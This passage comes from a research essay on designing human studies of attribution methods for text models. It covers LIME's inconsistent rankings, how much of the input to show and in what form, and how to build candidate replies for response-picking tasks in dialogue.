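When people saw 40 words of a news text, they chose the true label only 21% to 26% of the time. If they were reading nearly the whole text, many of the answers counted as wrong may come from texts that fit two categories or have a questionable label.

### Do people and automatic tests agree?

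Lu and colleagues compared their human scores with results from earlier papers. LIME did worst with people but best on sufficiency and necessity, which test whether the model's prediction stays the same when the model is given only the highlights and when the highlights are removed. LIME's sufficiency was 0.06 (lower is better), compared with 0.13 for Integrated Gradients and 0.29 for random highlights. Its necessity was 0.32 (higher is better), compared with 0.17 for Integrated Gradients and 0.04 for random highlights.

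Three other measures agreed fully with the human ranking, but each covered only two or three of the methods. The two measures that covered only two methods each had a 50% chance of agreeing by luck.

The disagreement about LIME could mean that it finds words that matter to the model but look meaningless to people. Consistent with this, LIME's highlights in the same comparison scored 0.280 for how well they matched the passages human annotators marked, barely above the 0.259 for random highlights. However, the earlier papers made their own highlights, so people and the model were not necessarily judging the same words.

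Human and automatic tests agree better when researchers use the same methods and data for both. The dialogue study found the same order of methods for people and for the model when it removed the top fifth of the message. Vo and colleagues' results also match if undecided answers count as wrong. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) found a moderate correlation between human and automatic results. Its participants guessed the model's output with the whole text visible and the important words highlighted.

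### Why LIME comes first in one study and last in another

LIME's poor result in 2024 was most likely due to the software settings, especially the number of altered versions of each text that LIME learned from. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 5,000, as did Vo and colleagues. This is also the default in ELI5, one of several programs that include LIME. Lu and colleagues used another of these programs, Captum, with its default settings. The default number is 25, according to the documentation page for Captum's *Lime*.

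Nguyen's results show how much the number of altered versions matters. Nguyen deleted words from film reviews in LIME's order until a neural network's prediction changed. This took an average of 19.7% of the words when LIME had used 500 altered versions and 6.6% when it had used 5,000. Deleting words in random order took 68.4%.

Captum also treats every number in the input as a separate feature unless the user groups them. BERT represents each token with 768 numbers, so a text of 256 tokens has almost 200,000 features, and 25 altered versions are too few to show which of them matter. Lu and colleagues don't give the number of versions or the release of Captum they used, so this explanation is not certain. But their comparison of the methods' top 40 words supports it. LIME shared between 28% and 30% of its words with each of the other six methods, and nearly random choices would produce such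 an even overlap. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the many variants of LIME, so the name alone doesn't identify which one a study tested.

The number of highlighted words may also matter. On news, LIME was last with 5 words (33%) and first with 30 (82%). But it did best in 2019 with three words, so showing few words can't fully explain its last place on news.

Undecided answers can change the ranking even when the highlights stay the same. The table compares two invented methods. With method A, people give 60 right answers and 10 wrong answers, and are undecided 30 times. With method B, they give 70 right answers and 30 wrong answers.

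| Scoring rule | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out undecided answers | 86% | 70% |
| Count undecided answers as wrong | 60% | 70% |
| Score from −1 to 1, everyone confident | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Method A does better under the first and third rules and worse under the second. LIME highlights many common words, so it tends to resemble method A. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by reporting right, wrong and undecided answers separately.

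### From labels to replies

A single word can be enough to identify a label. A film review containing "worst" is usually negative, whatever else it contains. In a conversation, the same word could call for sympathy, an apology or a question about what happened. This may be why people matched 84.4% of labels from about 4% of a review, but picked the right reply only 56% of the time from a fifth of a message, even with the best method. Random guessing would also score differently on the two tasks, at 50% with two labels and 25% with four replies.

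The labels "positive" and "negative" are the same for every text, so an options-only condition, where people see the options but none of the input, would be pointless because people could only guess. Replies have their own words and topics, which people can compare with each other and with the highlights, so an experiment with replies has to measure how often people pick the right one without seeing the input.

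The choice of answer key also matters more for dialogue than for classification. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, its label matches the true label for nine texts in ten. A dialogue model will rarely write the same reply as a human, so the two keys differ on almost every question.

The ranking of methods doesn't carry over from labels to replies either. Attention averaged over all layers was among the three best methods in Lu and colleagues' study, 36 points above random highlights on film reviews and 13 on news. In the dialogue study, attention did slightly worse than random highlights. The two studies also used different models and a different number of words, so the change from labels to replies may not be the only cause.

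## How much of the input should people see, and in what form?

Researchers have shown people as little as three words of a text and as much as half of it, either as one continuous passage or as scattered words. These choices can change a score about as much as the choice of attribution method does.

### From 10% to 50% of a film review

Hua Shen and colleagues tested length directly in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022). They built LimitedInk, a classifier in which one part picks a set share of the words in a text and another part predicts the label from those words alone. They trained a separate version for each of five lengths, from 10% to 50% of the text. Mechanical Turk workers saw the words LimitedInk picked from 100 film reviews it had classified correctly, and guessed whether each review was positive or negative.

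For comparison, the researchers made random highlights at each length. They split these into about as many separate pieces as there were in LimitedInk's highlights, because they had trained LimitedInk to favor phrases over single words.

Five lengths and two kinds of highlights gave ten versions of every review. Someone who saw a review at 30% and then at 10% would remember words that the shorter version hides, so the researchers divided 200 workers into ten groups and gave each group only one version of each review. In every set of five reviews, a group saw one review at each length. In the end, 110 workers took part and made about 5,800 judgements. The published layout assigns five groups to LimitedInk and five to random highlights. If that stayed the same throughout, different people judged the two kinds of highlights, and some of the difference in results could come from the workers rather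 than the highlights.

When the highlights covered 10% of a review, people were right 61% of the time with LimitedInk's highlights and 63% with random ones. With roughly 580 judgements per condition, the two-point gap could easily be chance. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but their test compares which labels people chose, not how often they were right. Their standard deviations, 0.71 and 0.54, are too large for answers coded only as 1 or 2, where the maximum is 0.5. The figures may include answers from workers who ticked a third option, for reviews that appeared empty. The safest reading is that LimitedInk's shortest highlights helped no more than random words.

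For the longer highlights, the paper gives F1 scores for each label, which the table averages across the two labels. The F1 score for negative reviews combines how often people were right when they called a review negative with the share of negative reviews they found.

| Share of words shown | LimitedInk | Random highlights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.705 | 0.675 | 0.030 |
| 30% | 0.770 | 0.705 | 0.065 |
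| 40% | 0.805 | 0.705 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 0.815 | 0.745 | 0.070 |

LimitedInk's scores level off near 40% of the text, while most earlier work on these reviews extracted 10% to 30%. The gap between LimitedInk and random highlights must also shrink at some point, because at 100% both are the whole review. A study that tests only one length could measure the gap at its widest or miss it.

The poor result at 10% probably has more to do with which words LimitedInk picked than with how few there were. Film reviews in this collection's test set average 795 tokens, according to Jain and colleagues, so 10% of a review is about 80 tokens. People in Chen and colleagues' study usually matched the model's label from only ten words, though the reviews were different.

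### Passages and scattered words

Jain and colleagues tested layout with their system, FRESH. They used 100 film reviews, showing 30% of each, and 100 items from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, showing 20%. For MultiRC, people saw a question, a proposed answer and part of a text, and said whether the answer was correct.

FRESH can highlight either one passage or scattered tokens. The passage is the unbroken run of k tokens with the highest total score, and the scattered tokens are the k highest-scoring tokens anywhere in the input. Three workers judged each item, and the table gives the share of items for which their majority answer was correct.

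| Highlights chosen by | Film reviews, passage | Film reviews, scattered | MultiRC, passage | MultiRC, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| An earlier method, from 2016 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Random choice | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

On film reviews, a random passage did nearly as well as the scattered words that FRESH chose. This makes sense, because 30% of an average review is about 240 tokens, and most reviewers reveal their opinion somewhere in a passage that long.

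FRESH passages beat random scattered words by 27 points and random passages by 8. The other 19 points come from showing a passage instead of scattered words, so random highlights need the same layout as the highlights they are compared with.

The MultiRC results are harder to interpret. About 57% of the test items have the same correct answer, so someone who always gave that answer would match most of the scores in the table fairly closely. With only 100 items, FRESH's four-point lead over random passages could be due to chance. People who saw the passages marked by human annotators scored 0.87, so the task was possible when the right words were shown.

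People also found passages easier to read than scattered words. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated random passages from film reviews 3.80 and random scattered words 2.07. They rated FRESH's scattered words 3.63, probably because high-scoring words are often next to each other.

The layout made almost no difference to the model, whose F1 scores on film reviews were 0.93 or 0.94 with either scattered words or passages. So passages mainly help the human reader, but they can leave out words that the method ranked highly. Suppose a method scores the words in "I did not, in the end, like it" and gives "not" 5, "like" 4 and everything else 0. The best two scattered words, "not" and "like", total 9 and show the writer's opinion. The best two-word passage, such as "did not", scores only 5 and doesn't show it. Scattered words are a sensible choice for short messages, where the important words are often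 few and not next to each other.

### Words and sentences

Showing whole sentences is a natural compromise because they are readable and have clear boundaries. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compared highlighted words with highlighted sentences on film reviews and on Wikipedia articles, which people judged as promotional or neutral in tone. A third group saw no highlights. All three groups could see the whole text, so the study did not test masking.

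In both highlighted conditions, the researchers marked about 10% of the text, or one sentence in an average film review. If a sentence went over the limit, the highlight stopped partway through it. Each participant labelled 50 texts, and the researchers scored the answers against the true labels.

To combine accuracy and speed, Zafar and colleagues used a measure called the information transfer rate:

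ITR = I / t

I = Σ over i and j of (n_ij / N) × log( N × n_ij / (n_i × n_j) )

Here t is the average time per text and N is the number of texts. The person labelled n_i texts as i, n_j texts have the true label j, and n_ij texts meet both conditions. I is the mutual information, which is how much the person's answers reveal about the true labels.

Suppose half of the 50 texts are positive, and someone gets 20 of the 25 right for each label. With logarithms to base 2, I is 0.28 bits per text, and at 40 seconds per text the rate is 0.007 bits per second. Someone who guesses gets a rate close to zero, however fast they work. Going from 80% to 90% right nearly doubles I, so the measure depends heavily on accuracy. The paper labels its figures as bits, but they come from a software function that uses natural logarithms, so they are probably in nats (1.44 bits each). The unit doesn't affect comparisons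 between conditions.

| Highlights | Film reviews: accuracy | Seconds per text | ITR | Wikipedia: accuracy | Seconds per text | ITR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 42 | 0.009 | 0.62 | 46 | 0.0014 |
| Words | 0.80 | 42 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 63 | 0.0007 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 42 | 0.009 | 0.65 | 41 | 0.0018 |

Highlighted sentences did better than highlighted words on both datasets, but neither difference in accuracy was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Wikipedia rates come from 12 people who saw words and 15 who saw sentences, and the standard deviations are about as large as the averages. On film reviews, people were most accurate with no highlights.

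Highlighting sentences also worked better for people than for the model. Zafar and colleagues removed highlights from film reviews, most important first, until the model changed its prediction. They had to remove 15% of the text when they removed words and 61% when they removed sentences. The important words were spread throughout the review, so each sentence contained a few of them and many unimportant ones.

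### What the gaps give away

People can also learn something from the gaps in a masked input. The table shows the message "What would the roses cost me?" in five formats, with the same two words highlighted in each.

| Format | What people see | What they can learn besides the words |
|---|---|---|
| One blank per hidden word | __ __ __ roses cost __ | Word order, positions and the length of the message |
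| One blank per gap | __ roses cost __ | Word order and where something is missing |
| Dots of random length | ........ roses cost ... | The same, with no clue to the length |
| Highlights only | roses cost | Word order |
| Shuffled highlights | cost, roses | Nothing |

Tuan and colleagues used one blank per gap. Shen and colleagues used dots of random length so that workers couldn't tell how long the review was. Length may matter even more in a response-picking study, because long messages may tend to get long replies, and people could use length to choose between candidates. Showing a blank for every hidden word also makes the message easier to rebuild, since only some phrases have three words before "roses cost" and one after.

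Word order can decide the answer. "Not bad, good" and "not good, bad" contain the same three words, so shuffling makes them indistinguishable. Most attribution methods score each word but not the order of the words, so when people see the words in order, part of what they understand comes from the text rather than the scores. A condition with shuffled words would measure how large that part is. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues included one.

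It seems sensible to match the gaps to the way the attribution method treats a missing word. Leave-one-out deletes the word and closes the gap. Zafar and colleagues put a placeholder where the word had been. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the position but treat the word as unknown:

score of word i = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with word i unknown) ]

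The lower probability is an average over every word in the vocabulary that could fill the position, weighted by how well each word fits the rest of the prompt. Averaging can give a very different score from deleting the word. In the invented figures used earlier for LERG_S, deleting "roses" from "roses cost" cut the probability of "$20" from 0.040 to 0.010, for a score of 1.39. Suppose instead that the hidden word is equally likely to be "roses" or "tulips", and that "tulips" would give "$20" a probability of 0.030. The average is then 0.035 and the score is only 0.13, because the reply depends little on which flower is named. People do something similar when they see a blank before "cost" and think of words that would fit, so showing one blank per hidden word would match this method most closely.

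### Colouring words in a visible text

Many tools leave the whole text visible and colour the important words, with stronger colours for higher scores. This doesn't work well for testing whether people can pick the right response, because they can ignore the colours, read the whole message and choose the best reply. Their results would then be a poor measure of the attribution method.

People also misread the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English review sentences each, with randomly chosen colour strengths. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Since the colours directly showed each word's importance, nothing else should have affected the ratings.

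Colour strength had by far the largest effect, but other things mattered too:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word, up to about eight letters. Longer words have a larger coloured area.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings.
- Ratings drifted upwards over the course of the experiment.

The effect of word length also appeared in a German study with 25 people and in a third study that used real scores from Integrated Gradients. Replacing the colours with a bar chart above the words removed this effect, but most of the other distortions remained.

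Masking avoids the problem of colour strength because each word is either visible or hidden, but a word that barely made the cut-off looks the same as the most important one. People can also still rely on their own idea of what should matter. One of Schuff and colleagues' participants gave a red full stop a rating of only 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important. People in a response-picking study would probably ignore a highlighted full stop too.

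### From a ten-word message to a prompt of thousands of words

Tuan and colleagues showed people 20% of each message, or two words of a ten-word message. For a 5,000-word prompt, 20% is 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read. With that much text, the task is closer to reading a shortened document than to the puzzle of working from two words.

Long prompts also make random highlights more informative, because important words tend to repeat. If each word has a 20% chance of being visible, a word that occurs ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of appearing at least once. People can then work out the topic from random highlights, so even a very good attribution method has little room to do better.

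If people see a fixed number of words, they see a larger share of a short input than of a long one. Ten words are all of a ten-word message but 0.2% of a 5,000-word prompt. Researchers whose inputs vary widely in length should therefore report both the number and the share of words shown, and give separate results for short and long inputs.

For long prompts, whether people see words or sentences probably matters more than what percentage they see. Ten words scattered across a 5,000-word prompt would mean little to most readers, while a few whole sentences might be enough. Sentences are also easier to score. The prompts in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) average about 15 sentences, which can be combined in 32,768 ways. The words in a 300-word prompt can be combined in about 10^90 ways,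 so any method that tries combinations can cover only a tiny fraction. Results are also more stable with fewer units. When Zafar and colleagues ran a Shapley method ten times on the same film reviews, the top quarter of sentences overlapped far more from run to run than the top quarter of words did. This advantage disappeared when they scored single words and added up the scores by sentence, so it is better to score whole sentences from the start.

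Some questions need units smaller than a sentence. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, argue that readers often want the source of one number, year or name, and that a response sentence can contain several facts from different places. In their example, a model recommends a medicine and mentions its effect on migraines and its risk to the liver. A single source sentence could cover one and miss the other. Their method scores individual tokens, and on 1,319 questions it traced marked words in the answer to the right passage about 92% of the time.

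Whole sentences can also point to the style of a response instead of its topic. In an example from Rezaee and colleagues, the prompt asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six", and ends with "Explain like I'm five." For one sentence of the response, their method gave 82% of the importance to the request for a simple explanation and 18% to the question itself. That could be accurate, since the response talks about boxes of cookies. But someone who saw only "Explain like I'm five" could recognise a childish answer without knowing what it should be about. Whether they picked the right response would depend on whether the distractors were childish too.

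None of these newer methods seems to have been tested this way. Rezaee and colleagues mainly compared their sentence rankings with those of other language models and ran sufficiency and necessity tests. Xiao and colleagues used sources that people had labelled in advance, but did not ask anyone to use the highlights. The abstract of Shilpika and colleagues describes experiments on eight models and seven prompts, with no participants. Recent methods are therefore available for both words and sentences, but these papers don't show which unit people would do better with on a long prompt.

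### Test several lengths and report the curve

No single length is right for every input, and the ranking of methods can change with length, as LIME's rank did in Lu and colleagues' news study. Studies should therefore test several lengths, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the input, and publish the score at each one. Random highlights should also be tested at each length, in the same layout as the real ones. The options-only and full-input conditions provide the scores at 0% and 100%.

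Showing people highlights of several lengths also recovers some of the information that masking removes. If people do well with the top 5% of words and gain little from the next 15%, the method has probably put the most useful words first. With only a score at 20%, researchers can't distinguish this method from one that ranks the same words in an arbitrary order. Accuracy won't necessarily rise steadily as more words are shown, since an extra word can mislead people, as the flips in Lu and colleagues' study suggest.

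The cost is manageable for short messages. A study with 200 messages, four lengths, two kinds of highlights (one attribution method and random) and three answers per question needs 4,800 answers. That is slightly more than Tuan and colleagues collected, and at their rate of three cents per answer it would cost $144. Each message would have eight versions with three answers each, so researchers would need at least 24 people so that nobody saw the same message twice. They should also choose the lengths before seeing any results, because otherwise they could easily report only the length at which their own method looks best.

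## Which replies should people choose between?

The difficulty of a response-picking study and the best score people could get both depend on the candidate replies. Even when people can see the whole conversation, they often fail to pick the reply that actually came next.

### How well people do with nothing hidden

In *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016) showed people up to six turns of a conversation and five possible next replies. One was the real reply, and the other four were random picks from the same collection. The conversations came from film subtitles, Twitter and chat rooms for technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. The participants were 145 Mechanical Turk workers and eight "lab experts", volunteers from a computer science department who knew the technical terms. Everyone gave a first and a second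 choice.

| Real reply was (%) | Films | Twitter | Ubuntu help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers' first choice | 65.9 | 74.1 | 52.9 |
| Lab experts' first choice | 69.7 | 88.4 | 83.8 |
| Crowd workers' first or second choice | 79.8 | 82.3 | 69.4 |
| Lab experts' first or second choice | 94.0 | 98.4 | 87.8 |

Random guessing would score 20% with one choice and 40% with two. The Ubuntu figures for crowd workers exclude ten people who said they knew Ubuntu well, but those ten did no better, scoring 52.0%.

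Film dialogue was hard even for the experts, probably because the lines are short and readers can't see the scene. In one question, the whole conversation was "yo" and "damone. it's mark", and the candidates included "tomorrow". Knowledge mattered most on Ubuntu. There were only eight experts, but their lead of 31 points is far too large to be luck. They also spent about 50% more time on the survey, so some of the lead may come from answering more carefully.

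A full-input condition therefore needs the same kind of participants as the masked one. If experts see the full input and hurried crowd workers see only the highlights, the highlights will look worse than they are. These results also suggest a better reading of the 56% from the 2021 dialogue study. If people would have scored only about 75% with the whole message, 56% is much closer to the upper limit than it would be if that limit were 100%.

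### More candidates or better distractors

Adding candidates is the easiest way to make a question harder. In *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015) tested programs with one wrong reply and with ten. *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (2019), a competition for dialogue systems, used up to 120,000 candidates. Lists for people must stay short because people have to read every candidate.

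A simple model shows how much the quality of distractors matters. Suppose that each distractor has a probability q of still looking possible after someone has read the highlights. If the person never rejects the right reply and guesses among whatever is left, then with k candidates

accuracy = [1 − (1 − q)^k] / (k × q)

With four candidates, accuracy is 86% if the distractors are weak (q = 0.1) and 47% if they are tempting (q = 0.5). With ten candidates and weak distractors, it is 65%. Making three distractors more tempting therefore makes the question harder than adding six weak ones does, and participants need less time to answer.

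The source of the distractors also determines what people need to understand.

| Source of the distractors | What people need to work out | Shortcut that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Other conversations | The topic | Pick the only reply that is on topic or repeats a highlighted word |
| Another point in the same conversation | What this message asks for | Pick the reply that sounds like an answer to something |
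| Replies similar to the right one | Details, such as who is doing what | Pick the reply that most resembles the others |
| Replies written to mislead, using words from the message | What the words mean together | Avoid replies that are long or force in a word |
| Edited copies of the right reply | One or two specific facts | Pick the most natural wording |
| The model's other outputs for the same input | Why the model gave this reply and not another | Pick the best-written reply |

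Distractors drawn at random from other conversations are the most common and the weakest. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection*, tested a program that only compares the words in a conversation with the words in each reply. It picked the right reply out of four 67.1% of the time with random distractors, but only 46.1% of the time when the distractors shared important words with the right reply. In one of these harder questions, a tourist has just shown a stranger which button to press on a camera. The right reply is "Do I have to focus it?", and all three distractors, such as "But I do have ninja focus", also contain the word "focus".

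In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) had people write wrong replies that reuse words from the conversation. After someone calls push-ups "a piece of cake", one wrong reply is "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" Their best program judged replies correctly 88% of the time when the wrong ones were random, but 67% when they were written to mislead. The misleading replies were also longer, averaging 13.8 words to the valid replies' 10.1, so people could do better than chance by choosing the shortest reply. Researchers who use misleading replies like these should match them to the valid ones in length.

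Distractors that repeat words highlighted by one attribution method also make the comparison unfair, because they will mislead people who see that method's highlights more than people who see another's. It is fairer to choose the repeated words from the whole message before running any of the methods.

The candidate replies for each message also need to be the same for every attribution method. Sato and colleagues used response selection to rank ten dialogue systems and compared the ranking with human ratings. Across 100 random draws of distractors, the correlation ranged from 0.06 to 0.67. The draw alone could determine which system looked best, and presumably which attribution method did too.

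The model's other outputs are the most realistic distractors. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022) collected replies from several response generators for the same point in a conversation and had people mark the appropriate ones. A program trained with random distractors ranked an appropriate reply first 48.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for one trained with the replies people had rejected. Learning to reject replies about other topics did not prepare the program well for choosing between real alternatives. This result is about programs, but it is a reason to doubt that people who score well with random distractors would also score well with harder ones.

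### When several replies would do

Any of these sources can produce a distractor that is also a good reply. Sai and colleagues had people check 500 random distractors, and the checkers confirmed 95% as irrelevant. At that rate, about 14% of questions with three distractors have a second acceptable answer (1 − 0.95^3), and with nine distractors it is 37%. Sai and colleagues had also left out short replies that fit almost anything, such as "I don't know", which would have made the problem worse.

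The most direct remedy is to screen the distractors. Sato and colleagues found ten possible distractors for each conversation and had five people rate, from 1 to 5, how appropriate each one was. They dropped a distractor if at least three people gave it 3 or more. They also dropped the whole question if at least three people gave the right reply 3 or less, which removes conversations where the real reply makes little sense.

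Screeners need to see the full input. Someone who sees only the highlighted word "cost" can't know that a reply about the price of tulips is wrong because the message was about roses. A participant who picks the tulip reply should lose the point, since the highlights left out the roses. But a reply that fits the whole message should never count as wrong just because it came from another conversation.

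Screeners won't always agree. In *Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, 2019), four experts rated replies from 1 to 5. For conversations from DailyDialog, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.196, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Sato and colleagues' raters had a similar kappa of 0.22 when every score counted separately, but 0.63 when the scores were merged into "appropriate" and "not appropriate". A yes-or-no question is probably enough for screening.

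Another remedy is to accept more than one answer. Hedayatnia and colleagues let people mark any number of replies as appropriate, or none, and people accepted 32% of the replies in their test set. This is more realistic than assuming that only one reply can be right, but it changes the odds of guessing correctly. With two right replies out of four, a blind guess is right half the time. If people have to find both, guessing succeeds one time in six. Accepting several answers makes sense only if people are asked which replies are appropriate. If they are asked which reply the model gave, any other reply is wrong, however good it is.

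Asking people to rank the replies captures partial knowledge. The lab experts in the 2016 study, who had five candidates to choose from, missed the real film line 30% of the time with their first choice, but in about four-fifths of those cases it was their second choice. A common score for rankings is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for the right reply in first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Ranking takes longer, however, and when a question has two good answers, it only reduces the penalty for choosing the "wrong" one.

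A "cannot tell" option shows where the highlights are uninformative, but some people will use it much more readily than others. It also means something different from "none of these". *RAP-Net* (2019) describes a task from the 2019 competition that adds "no answer" to 100 candidates, for cases where none of them is right. Choosing "no answer" is a judgement about the candidates, whereas someone who chooses "cannot tell" is only saying that they don't know, which has no right or wrong answer.

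Screening helps most because it is the only one of these remedies to remove bad questions before anyone answers them. A sensible design would screen the distractors, require a choice, and ask separately whether the choice was a guess. This keeps the information that a "cannot tell" option would provide without letting cautious people skip the hard questions.

### Datasets with checked candidates

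Researchers can take some candidate sets from existing datasets. Sai and colleagues' DailyDialog++ extends DailyDialog, the collection that the 2021 study used. It has five new valid replies for each of about 19,000 conversations, and five misleading ones for about 11,000 of them. Two people checked each misleading reply and removed or rewrote any that were borderline. Sato and colleagues' test set has 1,019 questions from DailyDialog, with three screened distractors each.

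*MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows how well people can do when the candidate replies are well chosen. Annotators turned English listening exams for Chinese students into questions with four replies, all on topic but only one of which makes sense. In one conversation, a customer who has left a phone at a restaurant praises the place. The right reply thanks her for the compliment, while one of the wrong ones apologises that she didn't have a good time. Inspectors threw out questions if they doubted that there was a single right answer. Three language-processing experts scored 93.8%, while a method that compared words scored 27.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

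Cui and colleagues also made a version in which a reply such as "Could you repeat that?" replaces one of the four options. If it replaces the right reply, it becomes the right answer. The experts scored 93.0% on this version, so people can handle an option much like "none of these" when they see the full conversation.

For *TIMEDIAL*, Qin, Gupta and colleagues (2021) hid a time expression in each of about 1,100 DailyDialog conversations and offered four ways to fill the gap, two of them correct. More than half of the wrong options reuse a phrase or number from the conversation. In one example, a man who needs a house for six weeks hears that the shortest let is two months. One wrong option, "My holiday is only two months," repeats the length just mentioned. People found both correct answers 97.8% of the time.

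These scores are far above the 53% to 88% in the 2016 study. Some of the difference is probably because the participants knew more about language, but the builders had also removed questions without a clear answer. A low full-input score can therefore come from bad candidates, which are worth checking before blaming the participants. A high score doesn't prove that the candidates are good, because a program that saw only the four *MuTual* replies still picked the right one 47.7% of the time.

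### The question has to match the answer key

The instructions need as much care as the candidate replies. Tuan and colleagues describe the task as choosing the "most appropriate" response, but on screen people had to choose "a better response", and the sample question asked for "the correct response". Only the reply that a human had originally given counted as correct, so anyone who found a more fitting reply among the distractors was marked wrong despite following the instructions.

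| Question | Answer key that matches it | What people have to think about |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply is most appropriate? | Any reply that screeners accept | What would make sense here |
| Which reply did the person give? | The original human reply | What this speaker probably said |
| Which reply did the model give? | The model's output | How this model behaves, including its mistakes |

Suppose again that the model answers "What would the roses cost me?" with "We have red ones and white ones", although the florist's reply, "They are only $20 a dozen", is more appropriate. If an attribution method correctly shows that the model relied on "roses" and ignored "cost", its highlights should lead people to choose the reply about colours. That choice counts as a success if people are asked which reply the model gave, but as a failure if they are asked either of the other two questions.

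"Appropriate" is also vague. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* that it is unclear what the term means for a particular system or how to measure it. They describe a rating scheme that separates making sense from being specific. "I don't know" makes sense after almost any question but isn't specific to any. Someone who mainly considers whether a reply makes sense may choose the vaguest one as the safest, while someone who looks for a link to the highlights will avoid it.

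Eskenazi and colleagues had experts rate each reply twice, first from the earlier conversation and then after seeing how the user reacted. In 35% of cases, the experts gave a lower rating the second time. One reply explained well why a climb was difficult, but the user then changed the subject. A reply can be appropriate without being what the other person wanted, so "best reply" could reasonably mean the most appropriate one or the one the person most wanted.

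The most relevant question for testing explanations of a model is which reply the model gave, but it is also the hardest for people who have never seen the model's replies. They would need to see some examples first. If the attribution method explains a human reply, as LERG does, the question should be which reply the person gave.

### Building a candidate set

Suppose a hotel guest writes, "My flight lands at eleven at night. Can someone still pick me up from the airport?" Three of the 16 words are highlighted, so people see only "__ lands __ night __ pick __". They then try to choose the reply the hotel gave.

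| | First draft | Second draft | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reply | Yes, our driver can meet you at midnight. | Yes, our driver can meet you at midnight. | Yes, our driver can meet you at midnight. |
| Distractor | I prefer the blue curtains. | Yes, our driver can meet you at noon. | Yes, our driver can meet you at noon. |
| Distractor | OK. | Yes, our kitchen can feed you at midnight. | Yes, our kitchen can feed you at midnight. |
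| Distractor | Of course, we'll send a car. | Yes, our driver can wake you at midnight. | Yes, our kitchen can feed you at noon. |

Each distractor in the first draft has a different problem. The reply about curtains has nothing to do with travel, and "OK" fits almost any request. The offer of a car is as good as the right reply, so someone who understood the message perfectly could still be marked wrong.

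Every distractor in the second draft is wrong for a clear reason, and all four replies have eight words. But three replies mention the driver, three mention midnight, and only the right reply has main parts that all appear in other replies. Someone who saw none of the message could find the right reply by choosing the most typical one.

The final set removes this clue. The driver, the kitchen, midnight and noon each appear twice. To find the right reply, people need to know that the guest wants a lift and that it will be late. Highlights that show only one of these facts leave two possible replies, so the expected score is 50%. Highlights that show neither leave all four, so the expected score is 25%.

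This set of replies still tests only two facts. If the model relied heavily on the word "airport", highlighting it would help people choose only as far as it suggested a driver. The replies are also so alike that people may notice the pattern after a few questions, so a real study should vary the wording between questions. Screeners would still have to confirm that nobody finds noon acceptable.

### When a current language model writes every candidate

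Hedayatnia and colleagues generated responses mostly with versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and people rejected about 68% of the replies in the test set. If every reply had that chance of rejection, people would reject all three randomly chosen alternatives in 31% of questions. Current models give far fewer bad replies. If people accepted 90% of a current model's replies, they would reject all three alternatives in only 0.1% of questions.

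Several answers to the same prompt make a poor set of candidates. Many will say the same thing in different words, and the highlighted words will usually support all of them equally. Where the answers do differ, the difference may be due to chance, which people can't predict from any highlight. Researchers who want to use such answers should treat paraphrases as one answer and keep only answers whose differences depend on the input.

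Researchers can also prompt a model to write wrong replies. In *SLIDE* (2024), GPT-4 wrote five valid and five misleading replies for each conversation in two collections that had no misleading ones. People then checked a sample of 1,200 replies. *DRE* (2025) used the same approach but also had the model revise its replies. This is much cheaper than paying people to write wrong replies, but the results still need screening because a reply meant to be wrong may turn out to be acceptable.

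It seems better to use the model's real answers to slightly different prompts. For the hotel message, researchers could change "eleven at night" to "eleven in the morning", change the request for a lift to a request for a meal, or change both. The model's answers to the original and the three altered messages would form a set like the final one above. The replies would be similar in style and quality, so people couldn't find the right one just by looking for the best writing. If researchers instead mixed one human reply with three from a language model, the human reply could stand out by its length or tone alone.

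Current models also write long answers and often begin by restating the question. An answer that opens with "Since your flight lands at eleven at night" lets people match it to the highlights without understanding either. Reading four answers of 300 words also takes about five minutes. Asking the model for a one-sentence answer that doesn't repeat the question would solve both problems, but that instruction becomes part of the input, so researchers should add it before they calculate the highlights. If they shorten the answers afterwards, people will choose between replies that the highlights don't explain.

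## What else could produce a high score?

People can pick the right reply for reasons unrelated to how well the attribution method works. The table lists four of these reasons, each with a control that can detect it.

| Rival cause | Control: what people see | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The candidates give the answer away | The candidates and none of the input | People score well above the guessing rate |
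| Any few words are enough | Randomly chosen words, equal in number and layout | Random highlights do almost as well as the real ones |
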